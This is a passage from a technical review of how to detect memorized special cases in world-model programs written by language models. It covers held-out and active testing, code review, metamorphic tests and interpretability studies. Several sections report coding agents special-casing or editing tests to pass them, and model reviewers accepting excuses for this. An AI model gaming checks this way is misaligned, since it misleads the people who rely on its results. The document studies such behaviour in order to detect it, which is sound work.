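A held-out set protects against memorization only while the synthesizer can't learn from it. Suppose `step_list` fails a held-out bump at (3, 1) and the tester returns the failure for repair. The synthesizer can then add a branch for (3, 1), as in the refinement loop, and the program can pass the next test while still having no rule for walls.

Choosing between programs by their held-out scores also weakens some of the protection against overfitting, even if the synthesizer never sees a failed case. Suppose 20 programs each have a true accuracy of 90%, make their errors independently, and take a test of 20 transitions. Each program has a 12% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 93%. The program with the best score will therefore usually have a perfect score, even though its true accuracy is 90%.

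The standard remedy is to split the data three ways. The synthesizer works from the training set, the developer compares programs and settings on a validation set, and the final program runs once on a test set not used for any earlier decision. If the developer then changes the program because of its test score, that set becomes another validation set, and the developer needs fresh data to test the revised program. A simulator can easily generate more data, but getting more may be impossible when only recorded data is available.

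Dainese and colleagues took a partial precaution on a benchmark of programming problems. The language model could memorize the expected outputs it saw and return them without solving the problem, so they took the examples for its prompts from only half of each problem's tests. The other half was not fully held out, because all the tests still counted toward the score that guided the search.

### Accuracy and play in published systems

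Dainese and colleagues measured the accuracy of their code world models on the same transitions that guided the search, so their main results include no held-out score. Their benchmark has 18 standard reinforcement-learning environments, six with discrete actions and 12 with continuous ones. For most environments, the transitions come from five trajectories of random actions and five of better but imperfect play. They also ran a planner with each program and scaled the planner's return so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the same planner with the true environment.

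With GPT-4 Turbo, the programs for discrete actions averaged 91% accuracy and a return of 0.81. Those for continuous actions averaged 40% and 0.26. Individual programs varied much more:

| Environment | Accuracy on the record | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking (a gridworld) | 100% | 0.98 |
| Taxi (a gridworld) | 99% | 0.87 |
| Blackjack | 93% | 0.41 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 42% | 0.88 |
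| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 33% | 0.69 |

Dainese and colleagues attribute the gap between accuracy and return mainly to final states, which are so rare in the record that a program can match nearly all of it and still mispredict the reward the planner is looking for. The two robots show the opposite pattern. The accuracy score gives equal weight to the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode signal, so a program that gets only one of the three right scores 33%. The Ant's state has 27 numbers, and a planner can evidently do fairly well without an exact match on all of them. The difference between accuracy and return therefore doesn't measure overfitting in either direction.

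One of their side experiments, on a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, comes closer to a held-out test. In this gridworld, a written manual explains which item defeats which monster. GPT-4 received ten trajectories that all ended in failure. The program it wrote correctly predicted the reward for winning, which never appeared in those trajectories, and matched every transition in a second dataset that included wins. Because the manual supplied the information missing from the transitions, the result shows that a program can generalize from text, but not that the language model can infer a rule from data.

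Lehrach and colleagues used a held-out test set. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each program from the rules of a game and five recorded games. In the 100 test games, each player either moved at random or used a planner with the true rules, so the test included some competent play. The researchers also measured accuracy during later matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly.

| Game | Training | Test | Later matches |
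|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and invented variants of tic-tac-toe and chess | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backgammon | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of War (invented) | 100% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 90.4% |

(Their text gives slightly higher figures for gin rummy, 84% in training and 79% on the test.) Every program that matched its whole record lost less than two percentage points on new transitions, so memorized cases can have done little harm in the situations that the test games reached. The written rules are probably a large part of the reason.

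The 90.4% for gin rummy is misleading. Gemini forfeited at least 99% of those games by failing to make a legal move, so few of them can have reached the complicated scoring at the end. Against a planner with the true rules, the agent using the learned program forfeited 94% of the games.

In Hand of War, the agent also played badly despite high transition accuracy, losing about 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. The likely cause is a separate function that guesses the hidden cards and scored 94% on the test. With a version that scored 100%, the agent won about 60% of these games, although its transition accuracy was slightly lower.

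### Tests in a changed environment

In addition to testing on new screens, Pan and colleagues modified the games. In lp85, where buttons move colored tiles, they rearranged the tiles on one level in two ways. The frozen rules predicted the next arrangement correctly in all 4,160 test cases. In ft09, the researchers changed the rule so that a click altered 110 or 146 cells rather than 38. The frozen rules flagged all 4,031 transitions under the new rule as inconsistent.

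A lookup table that rejected everything unfamiliar would also flag all 4,031 transitions, so the result is meaningful only because the same rules accepted every valid transition from new screens in the unchanged game. A rule that accepts everything would also accept those valid transitions, so Pan and colleagues also tested the rules on corrupted transitions, for example by swapping in the outcome of another step. In ls20, the simplified rules rejected more than 99% of these, so their higher acceptance rate did not come from being too permissive.

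Schwoebel and colleagues gave their smallest language model and two trained predictors the same 1,000 transitions from the software project. They then tested all three on the branch-covering probes and again on probes with values ten times as large.

| Predictor | Normal values | Values ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by the language model | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | 40% | 0% |
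| Copy of the nearest stored transition | 17% | 0% |

The program barely beat the neural network on the normal probes. Its score didn't change at the larger scale, where branches tied to recorded values would have stopped working. Its errors therefore seem to come mostly from a misunderstood rule rather than memorized cases. The normal probes alone could not have shown this.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general protocol called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment without rewards and may reset it as often as it likes. It then faces a task in a modified version of the environment, and only its behavior there counts toward the score. The protocol can therefore compare people, language models and programs, whatever form their knowledge takes.

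Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies the protocol to 43 small gridworlds, each with three tasks:

- **Masked frames.** The agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes partway through, and the agent has to report when.
- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

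Change detection is particularly hard for a predictor that only memorizes, because in a situation it hasn't stored, it can't tell whether a rule has changed.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better in every environment and on every type of task. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The models are also old, and a new comparison could well have a different result. Pan and colleagues' 2026 system cleared all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and its final runs took 43% as many actions as the human baseline. The benchmark also can't directly reveal memorized cases, because it scores behavior, not code.

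### Choosing actions that separate rival programs

Held-out tests use whatever transitions are available. In active testing, the tester looks for a situation where two programs that fit the record make different predictions, and has the agent try it. At least one of the programs must be wrong.

On the original layout, `step_rule` and `step_list` disagree only on the 34 bumps missing from the record. One of these is moving right from (3, 1), where `step_rule` predicts that the agent stays put and `step_list` predicts that it moves to (4, 1). The agent walks to (3, 1), tries the move and stays put, which eliminates `step_list`. With randomly chosen moves, it would take about seven attempts on average to distinguish the two programs.

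The trapdoor makes a harder case, because the single recorded fall from (7, 2) to (1, 1) has several explanations. Suppose the synthesizer has written a program for each of these four:

- a trapdoor at (7, 3)
- a one-way chute that works only when moving down from (7, 2)
- trapdoors at both (7, 3) and (8, 3)
- a timer that sends the agent home at step 23 of every episode

The table shows what each program predicts for three experiments, all at a step other than 23.

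| Experiment | One trapdoor | Chute | Two trapdoors | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right from (6, 3) | (1, 1) | (7, 3) | (1, 1) | (7, 3) |
| Move down from (7, 2) again | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (7, 3) |
| Move down from (8, 2) | (8, 3) | (8, 3) | (1, 1) | (8, 3) |

Moving right from (6, 3) is the best first experiment, because it eliminates two programs whatever happens. If the agent lands at (1, 1), moving down from (8, 2) shows whether there are one or two trapdoors. If it lands at (7, 3), repeating the original fall distinguishes the chute from the timer. Two experiments are therefore always enough. Starting with the repeated fall can take three, because if there is one trapdoor, it eliminates only the timer and leaves two more experiments to do.

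Schwoebel and colleagues also tried this strategy on their 108 candidate rules. At each step, the tester chose the action that best divided the remaining candidates. It identified the true rule after 11.2 transitions on average, while random actions took 14.7 and left two rules unsettled. Part of the improvement came from how the tester broke ties. When several actions divided the candidates equally well, it favored the one that builds up debt, because the researchers knew that some rules differ only at high debt.

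A tester that looks one step ahead needs such a hint because the useful experiment may take several steps to set up. On the grid, a program that wrongly lets an agent with the key walk through walls behaves like `step_rule` until the agent has the key, so no single move from the start can distinguish them. The tester has to plan a route to the key, pick it up and then walk into a wall.

Active testing also can't find errors that all the candidates share. `step_rule` and `step_list` both predict that the agent can walk through the locked door, so a search for disagreements never sends the agent there. Random moves would eventually take it there, so a sensible test includes some moves that aren't chosen to expose disagreements.

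People seem to run experiments of this kind without instruction. In AutumnBench, people reset every environment at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat far more of their earlier actions than the models did. On the grid, repeating the route to (7, 2) with one extra step would show whether the fall depends on the place or the time. Warrier and colleagues think people use resets to test hypotheses, but note that their data shows only an association.

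### Situations that testing cannot reach

An error stays hidden if neither the recorded transitions nor any new experiment reaches a situation where it matters. Suppose a program wrongly lets an agent with the key walk through walls. If the tester's agent never reaches the key, the program passes every test. The error is harmless if no agent can ever get the key, but it becomes a problem if a more capable agent later uses the same program and gets it.

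In a very small environment, a tester can check every reachable state and transition. Aguilar Martín compared a synthesized tic-tac-toe program with the true rules on all 5,478 reachable states and their 16,167 transitions, and found no mismatch that could affect play. The program listed legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over, but a planner never uses the move list in those positions. Checking every state is impractical for the larger games, such as the board game Trike, which has more than 3 million reachable states.

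A tester who controls the simulator can also set the state directly, for example by placing the key in the agent's hands. Such states are useful for testing but can be harmful as training data. When Aguilar Martín gave the larger of two language models artificial states that demonstrated the missing tiebreak, it produced a program that matched only 0.4% of transitions. This was a single run, so it suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure it.

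Ordinary use of the program exposes only some of the remaining errors. On the layout with the shifted wall, a planner that relies on `step_list` soon sends the agent into the wall's new position, exposing one error. But the planner also avoids the wall's old position at (4, 2), so the agent never tries to move right from (3, 2) and never produces the transition that would expose the other.

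## Finding memorized cases by reviewing the code

Anyone who reads `step_list` can see the entry for (3, 2) that a planner never exposes. Code review can therefore find memorized cases that testing hasn't reached. It can also raise false alarms, because a genuine exception such as the trapdoor looks much the same on the page. Reading works best together with experiments on the program, most of which need no new transitions. A person or a program could review world-model code in five steps:

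1. Search the code for signs that it refers to particular observations.
2. Replay the record and count the distinct transitions that each branch handles.
3. Remove conditions, then branches, one at a time, and replay the record after each removal.
4. Transform the recorded states in ways that should have a known effect on the prediction, and check that they do.
5. For each suspicious part that remains, find an observation that would show whether it is right.

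### A program to review

The invented program below models the grid with the hidden trapdoor. A refinement loop wrote it from 60 distinct transitions, all on the original layout, and it matches every one.

```python
MOVES = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1),
         "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}

# Sticky floor stops the agent from leaving in these directions.
STICKY_FLOOR = {((5, 3), "left"), ((6, 8), "down")}

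def step(state, action):
    x, y = state["agent"]
    carrying = state["key"] == "carried"
    if action == "pickup":
        if state["key"] == (x, y):
            return {**state, "key": "carried"}
        return state
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    if ((x, y), action) in STICKY_FLOOR:
        return state
    if target in state["walls"] and not carrying:
        return state
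    if target == state["door"] and not carrying:
        return state
    if target == (7, 3):
        return {**state, "agent": (1, 1)}
    return {**state, "agent": target}
```

The program has two memorized cases. One is the condition `not carrying` in the wall rule, which belongs only in the door rule. Because of it, the program predicted that an agent with the key could walk through walls. The agent then bumped into walls twice while carrying the key, and the loop patched those two failures with the other memorized case, the table `STICKY_FLOOR`. The branch for (7, 3) is a real exception. The reviewer doesn't know any of this in advance.

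### Signs in the text

Some signs of memorization are visible without running the program:

- coordinates, object identifiers or step numbers in a condition
- a long chain of conditions that together may single out one transition
- a table whose keys are whole states, or combinations of position and action
- a branch that returns a constant instead of computing a result from the state
- a comment that mentions a particular observation
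- code that opens the file of recorded transitions

The last two occur in practice. Zhong and colleagues show a function with a comment naming the test that the code special-cases. Rodionov's prompts forbid the fixed-interface agent from loading recorded observations into the model, but the controller never checks the code for this.

A program can do much of this search. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to audit code that had already passed its tests. The agent extracts strings and numbers from the code, looks for the same values in the tests, and judges each match separately, because common values such as 0 often match by coincidence. It also looks for chains of `if` statements that cover exactly the tested inputs, then changes those inputs slightly to see whether the code still works.

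For a world model, the record takes the place of the tests. On a small grid, almost every coordinate occurs somewhere in the record, so a single match is weak evidence of memorization. A match on a full combination, such as (5, 3) and "left", is stronger evidence. In the grid program, this search finds the table and the trapdoor branch. It misses the extra condition in the wall rule, which looks just like the correct condition in the door rule.

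A tidy structure isn't evidence of general rules either. *OPINE-World* describes a program that passed a check that its code was organized by object type, even though it gave several types the same static rule and sent others to a fallback.

### Branch support and deletion

Branch support is the number of distinct observed transitions on which a branch runs. The table shows branch support for the grid program and how many recorded transitions fail if the reviewer removes each part.

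| Part removed | Branch support | Transitions that then fail |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 1 | 1 |
| Trying to pick up a key that isn't there | 1 | 1 |
| `STICKY_FLOOR` | 2 (one per entry) | 2 |
| Wall rule | 6 | 6 |
| Door rule | 1 | 1 |
| Trapdoor | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary move | 48 | 48 |
| Only `not carrying` in the wall rule | – | 0 |

Five of the seven branches have a support of one or two, but three of those five are ordinary rules. Deleting a branch doesn't distinguish these rules from memorized cases either, because removing any of the five breaks only the transitions it handles.

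The last row is more useful because the record still matches without the extra condition in the wall rule. Once that condition is gone, the wall rule also covers the two bumps in `STICKY_FLOOR`, so the reviewer can remove that table too without breaking anything. A reviewer who tried to remove `STICKY_FLOOR` first would see two failures and keep it. The table had hidden the error in the wall rule by handling the only two transitions that contradicted it. So the reviewer should try deleting conditions before branches, and repeat the deletion tests after each successful removal.

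Reviewers should also count a table's support separately for each entry, because a table of 40 memorized moves is a single branch with a support of 40 and so looks like a well-supported rule.

A part of the code may be correct even if removing it breaks nothing. Suppose the agent had never touched the locked door, but the language model wrote the door rule anyway from general knowledge. No observed transition would support the rule, so removing it would break nothing. Yao and colleagues call code that the tests never execute a "ghost branch", and their agent checks whether the task description requires it. A reviewer who has a written description of the environment can do the same.

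### Transforming the state

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know the right output for an input. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and check for that effect. According to *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), a failed check strongly suggests a fault, but passing every check doesn't show that the program is correct.

Each test assumes a symmetry, meaning that some change to the state makes no difference to the rules:

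| Change | Expected prediction | Assumed symmetry | Example where it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the agent, walls, key and door together | Shifts by the same amount | Absolute position doesn't matter | A trapdoor at a fixed cell |
| Flip the map vertically and swap "up" and "down" | Flips too | Up and down are equivalent | A game with gravity |
| Rename the objects | Same, with the new names | Names are arbitrary labels | Objects move in alphabetical order |
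| Reorder a list of objects | Same, apart from the order | Order has no effect | The first object in the list wins a collision |
| Add 100 to the step counter | Same, with the later step number | Time doesn't matter | A turn limit |
| Give or take away the key | Same position | The key doesn't affect this move | A locked door |

If the reviewer shifts every recorded transition of the grid program 20 columns to the right, no coordinate in the code can match, and three of the 60 predictions are wrong. Two are the bumps in `STICKY_FLOOR`, where the program now predicts that the agent passes through a wall, and the third is the fall through the trapdoor. The program still predicts the six bumps without the key correctly, so this test does not reveal the extra condition in the wall rule.

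Changing the key reveals the memorized case. The code's predictions change for eight of the 58 recorded moves (leaving out the two attempts to pick up the key). In six of them, the agent bumped into a wall, but the code now wrongly predicts that it walks through. The other two are moves into the door, where the prediction should change because keys open doors. A reviewer has to know this to tell these two changes from the six errors.

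If the reviewer fixes the wall rule and removes the table, only the fall still fails the shift test. This time the program is right, because the trapdoor stays at (7, 3) on every layout and so breaks the assumed symmetry. The reviewer can't tell from the test result alone whether the program or the assumption is wrong.

Language models fairly often make false assumptions when they write the tests. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025), four models transformed existing test cases for two programming benchmarks. The best model's tests agreed with the reference solutions 85% of the time on one benchmark and 93% on the other, so 7–15% would have rejected correct code. But these tests are easy to reuse. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one well-chosen relation can generate millions of test cases, though with some unavoidable false positives.

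*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for memorization instead of reviewing the code they write. It compares how often seven models could repair faulty programs from two public collections with how often they could repair versions rewritten to behave the same way. A lower repair rate on the rewritten versions suggests that a model remembered the published program or its fix. Similarly, renaming everything in a well-known game before synthesis could show how much of a world model came from recall, but it wouldn't show whether the code special-cases observed transitions.

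### What each check can find

The checks differ in which of the four forms of memorized case they can find:

| Check | Literal branch | Lookup table | Extra precondition | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for values from the record | Yes | Yes, unless it is in a separate file | No | Only coordinates |
| Low branch support | Yes | If counted by entry | No | Rarely |
| Removing one part at a time | Only if another rule covers the case | Only if another rule covers the cases | If the record doesn't need it | No |
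| Shifting the map | If it names a position | If its keys contain positions | Rarely | Only coordinates |
| Changing an unrelated variable | If it tests that variable | If its keys contain that variable | Yes | No |
| Changing a number slightly | No | No | No | Yes |

The last check replaces a constant with nearby values and replays the record. If several values match the record, the record doesn't determine the constant, and the value in the code is a guess. This happens with the constant *k* in Schwoebel and colleagues' software project when debt stays low.

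A rule-like name such as `STICKY_FLOOR` may mislead a person or a language model reading the code into accepting sticky floors as part of the game. The name doesn't affect any check that runs the program, so `STICKY_FLOOR` fails the shift test just as it would if it were called `RECORDED_BUMPS`.

### Rare rules and memorized cases

The door rule, the trapdoor branch and each entry in `STICKY_FLOOR` have a support of one, but only the entries are memorized cases, so support alone can't identify memorization. This difficulty is well known in machine learning, where researchers call a rule that covers few training examples a small disjunct. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) notes that small disjuncts have a much higher error rate than large ones. According to *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011), they account for most of a classifier's errors, but removing them all makes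 its other rules worse.

Rare cases can also be useful. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* studied programs that classify new examples by comparing them with stored ones, and found that even atypical stored examples contributed to correct decisions more often than to errors. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) found that rules covering few examples were needed to recognize rare and exceptional cases. Low support is therefore a poor reason to delete a branch, though it does justify examining one.

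Held-out data doesn't fully solve this problem. Reduced error pruning simplifies a decision tree by removing any part that doesn't improve its accuracy on held-out data. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* explains that the method always removes parts that no held-out example reaches. A reviewer who applied it to the grid program, with 40 random moves as the held-out data, would delete the trapdoor code about half the time.

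Deleting rare branches can also leave a program that matches nearly every transition but plays worse, like the model without the tiebreak rule in Aguilar Martín's board game.

A useful observation keeps the coordinates the same and changes the supposed cause, or the reverse. Repeating the same transition doesn't help in a deterministic environment. For the `STICKY_FLOOR` entry at (5, 3), the agent could take the key to a layout without the inner wall and move left from the same cell. If it moves freely, the wall was the cause and the floor isn't sticky. For the door rule, the agent could try a layout with the door in a different place.

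The trapdoor isn't listed in the state, so its cause is harder to change. Entering (7, 3) from another side and at another time would rule out the chute and the timer. A fall there on another layout would very likely mean that the coordinates are the real condition. If no further observation is possible, it is probably best to keep the branch and mark it as unconfirmed.

### Automatic detectors of overfitted patches

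No study seems to measure how accurately reviewers find memorized cases in world-model code. Pan and colleagues come closest. Their simplification pass merged rules that were too specific to particular levels, but they measured the resulting predictions, not how many such rules the pass found or missed. The available error rates for code review come from ordinary software.

Automatic review has the longest history in program repair, where researchers have built detectors that try to identify patches that pass the tests without fixing the fault. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six of these detectors on two collections of patches for faulty Java programs. The first had 819 patches from ten older repair tools, and 129 of those patches were correct. The second had 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, which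 uses a language model, and 63 were correct.

Invalidator, a detector that runs the program, kept 92% of the older tools' correct patches but also accepted 65% of their overfitted ones. LLM4PatchCorrect, a language-model classifier, rejected 87% of the overfitted patches but also 55% of the correct ones. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no detector did significantly better than chance on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. For developers looking for a correct patch, picking patches at random worked better than using a detector in 71–96% of cases, depending on the detector.

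These results probably understate how well a detector could find memorized cases in world models, because a patch can be wrong for many reasons, including a missing rule, and may contain nothing as conspicuous as a pair of coordinates. But they show that a detector needs a simple baseline to compare against. On the grid program, flagging every branch with low support would find both entries of `STICKY_FLOOR` but would also raise four false alarms.

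### Language models as reviewers

Language models can do much better when the code is short and they are asked specifically whether it special-cases its tests. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), *EvilGenie*, coding agents worked on 154 hard programming problems and could read and edit most of the test cases. Seven language models then reviewed 308 submissions from two of the agents. These submissions included 12 confirmed cases of cheating or similar shortcuts.

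On clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Across all problems, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the cases and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other submissions. These rates are very uncertain because there were only 12 cases. People mainly checked submissions that some automated method had flagged, so there may have been more cases that every method missed.

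Both of GPT-5's misses came from a problem that had an incorrect test. The reviewer saw the problem and the code but not the tests, so code written to match the incorrect test could look like an honest mistake. A reviewer of world-model code should therefore see the recorded transitions as well as the program.

Gabor and colleagues also compared review with held-out tests. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The agent had cheated in seven of these. Three others used a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Another three submissions used a shortcut but passed both the visible and held-out tests.

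Review is less reliable for larger programs. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to review the successful cheating attempts on their impossible tasks. The two models caught 86–89% of the attempts on self-contained problems. On software with many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. The grid program is more like the self-contained problems, while a model with thousands of lines, such as PoE-World's, may be closer to the software with many files.

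Cheating seems easier to detect when a reviewer compares several pieces of work. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 artificial coding sessions, 249 of them without cheating. On a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it saw several together. Models identified code that targets particular tests more reliably than cheating that depends on context. A reviewer of world models could similarly compare several programs written from the same record. If only one contains a table of sticky floor, that table deserves a closer look.

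More recent evidence suggests that reading a program is a good way to decide what to test. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 submissions that had passed their benchmarks' tests, written by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. Their agent, based on GPT-5.5, looked for weaknesses in each submission and wrote tests to expose them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the submission failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behavior. By this standard, 34.4% of the submissions were wrong. This figure includes overlooked requirements as well as special-casing.

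One submission always reported a single failed deletion because the test happened to contain one conflicting record. The agent exposed this by varying the number of conflicts. Yao and colleagues note that the task's wording was partly to blame, so the fixed count doesn't prove that the model was gaming the test.

On three of the benchmarks, they also tried a method that required less work than the full audit. Tests written before the agent saw any submission caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected. Adding tests based on up to three submissions per task raised this to 72.4%. But the full audit confirmed only about half of this method's rejections, largely because some task descriptions were unclear. Both methods are hard to use on world models, mainly because they require a reference solution. A reviewer without one has to try the disputed action in the real environment.

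Programs that don't match the whole record also need review. *hacktrace* (2026) examined coding attempts that had failed the visible tests and classified about 7% of them as unsuccessful hard-coding or special-casing. A world model can likewise contain memorized cases for some transitions and still get others wrong.

Language models can also accept explanations too readily. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, one agent cited "backward compatibility" to justify code that contradicted its task, and Claude Opus 4 accepted this. Deshpande and colleagues found that model reviewers often excused cheating if the user in the session had accepted the result. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. A simple precaution is to remove the comments and replace the descriptive names before the review. The model would then see two arbitrary combinations of position and action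 in a table called `T1`, with no mention of a sticky floor.

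## What special cases do to the claim that the code is readable

A misleading name like `STICKY_FLOOR` does the most harm to people who read the code to learn about the environment, and researchers write world models as code partly for such readers. In the first version of their paper, Tang and colleagues argued that code lets people understand an agent's knowledge because "high-level programming languages are designed to be interpretable by humans". Dainese and colleagues list "interpretable" among the possible advantages of calling code instead of a language model. Khan and colleagues say the goal of this research is models that are "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans", and *PoE-World* describes its programs as "an interpretable interface for describing beliefs about how the world works".

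None of these papers appears to have tested the claim with human readers. Their experiments measure how well the programs predict and plan, and how much data the methods need.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, but the reader is a coding agent. They define a readable world model as one that such agents can examine and reason over. They gave an agent the source code of various environments, had it write programs that choose actions, and compared these with programs it wrote without the source. This tests whether the code is useful to a language model, but the code was the environments' own, so it contained no memorized cases.

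### Four meanings of "readable"

Calling a world model readable can mean at least four things:

- a person can understand each line
- a person can predict the program's output for a given state and action
- a person can state the environment's rules after reading the code
- a person can foresee what the environment will do in new states

The two functions from the first grid example show how much these can differ. The table is based on a hypothetical careful reader who has the code and the layout with the shifted inner wall, and who trusts the code completely.

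| Question | Reader of `step_rule` | Reader of `step_list` |
|---|---|---|
| What does this line do? | Can answer | Can answer |
| What does the program predict for the 39 moves into a wall? | All 39 right | All 39 right |
| What stops the agent? | Walls | Five combinations of position and action |
| What does the environment do on those 39 moves? | All 39 right | Three right |

Memorized cases don't make individual lines harder to understand. If anything, `STAYED` is easier to follow than the wall test, because the reader doesn't have to compute a target cell. *Mind-Studio* describes its programs as able to "expose the rules used to produce each transition". In a sense `step_list` does this too, but it exposes the program's own rules rather than the environment's.

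Predicting the output of `step_list` is also easy, because the list is short and separate from the rest of the code. Prediction gets harder when memorized cases and rules overlap, as in the program with the sticky floor. In that program, an agent that carries the key and moves left from (5, 3) stays put, because the table has an entry for that move. From (5, 2), one cell up, the program predicts that the same agent moves left into the same wall. A reader who works out one of these predictions and assumes the other matches it will be wrong.

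A reader may also mistake a list of cases for a rule. Two of the entries in `STAYED` stop the agent at column 4, so someone who knows gridworlds might well fill in the missing rule and conclude that the program has a wall there. The environment does have one, but the program lets the agent move right from (3, 3) into the wall between those two places.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes some of these meanings for machine learning models in general. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that simulatability could depend on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction. A lookup table of all 240 moves in the original grid needs only one lookup per prediction, but hardly anyone could keep the whole table in mind. Lipton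 suggests that unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact neural networks.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which is close to understanding each line of code. But readers can understand a line and still be misled by it. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because these patients received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would endanger them. The condition `not carrying` in the wall rule is just as easy to read and has a similar fault, because it reflects how the data was produced, not how walls work.

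### What makes a model hard to follow

People are generally better at working out what smaller models will do. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output, and then its output after a small change to the input. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

A model's readability depends on its arrangement as well as its size. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested several measures of how hard a decision tree is to understand against a user survey. The survey supported two new measures, one based on the depth of the tree's leaves and the other on the number of branches at each node on the path to a leaf. A chain of 39 literal branches resembles a very deep tree, because the code handles an ordinary move only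 after 39 tests have failed. Putting the same cases in a table replaces those tests with one.

Software developers often use a measure called cognitive complexity, which adds points for loops, conditions and sequences of logical operators, and more points if they are nested. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, tested it on data from ten earlier studies, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. They found these average correlations:

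| Measure of understanding | Correlation with cognitive complexity |
|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.54 |
| Correct answers | −0.13 |
| People's ratings of how easy the code is | −0.29 |
| Time and correctness combined | 0.40 |

More complex code took longer to understand, but the complexity measure was a poor predictor of whether people understood it correctly. Its correlation with correct answers ranged from −0.52 to 0.57 across individual studies. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think people may have compensated for harder code by spending more time on it.

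Memorized cases also add almost nothing to the measure's score when they are stored in a table. `step_rule` and `step_list` both score 1 because each contains a single `if`, and `step_list` would still score 1 with thousands of entries. If 39 memorized bumps were written as separate branches, each with an `if` and an `and`, they would score 78. Moving them into a table would cut the score to 1 without adding a rule.

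### Following a model and noticing its mistakes

A person can be good at predicting a model's output and still fail to notice that the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. For each apartment in the main comparisons, every version gave the same prediction, so only the presentation differed.

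In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than even those who saw no formula. So seeing the formula helped only when it had few features.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the study used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

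The likely cause is that the visible formula took up people's attention. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. For world-model code, this suggests asking readers what should happen in a situation before showing them the branch that handles it. The participants were members of the public reading formulas, so the results may not fully apply to programmers reading Python.

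### Reading code written by language models

Newer studies with programmers have similar findings. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line that checks whether a result has certain properties. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

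One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common. An incorrect assertion about it holds on both examples in the function's description but fails if the first list contains a shared element twice. Only 10% of those who saw the assertion recognized it as wrong. The assertion is much like a memorized case, since it holds on the examples that a reader is most likely to check.

Comments didn't improve programmers' accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. The comment "walls block the agent" above the faulty wall rule would similarly leave out the condition about the key.

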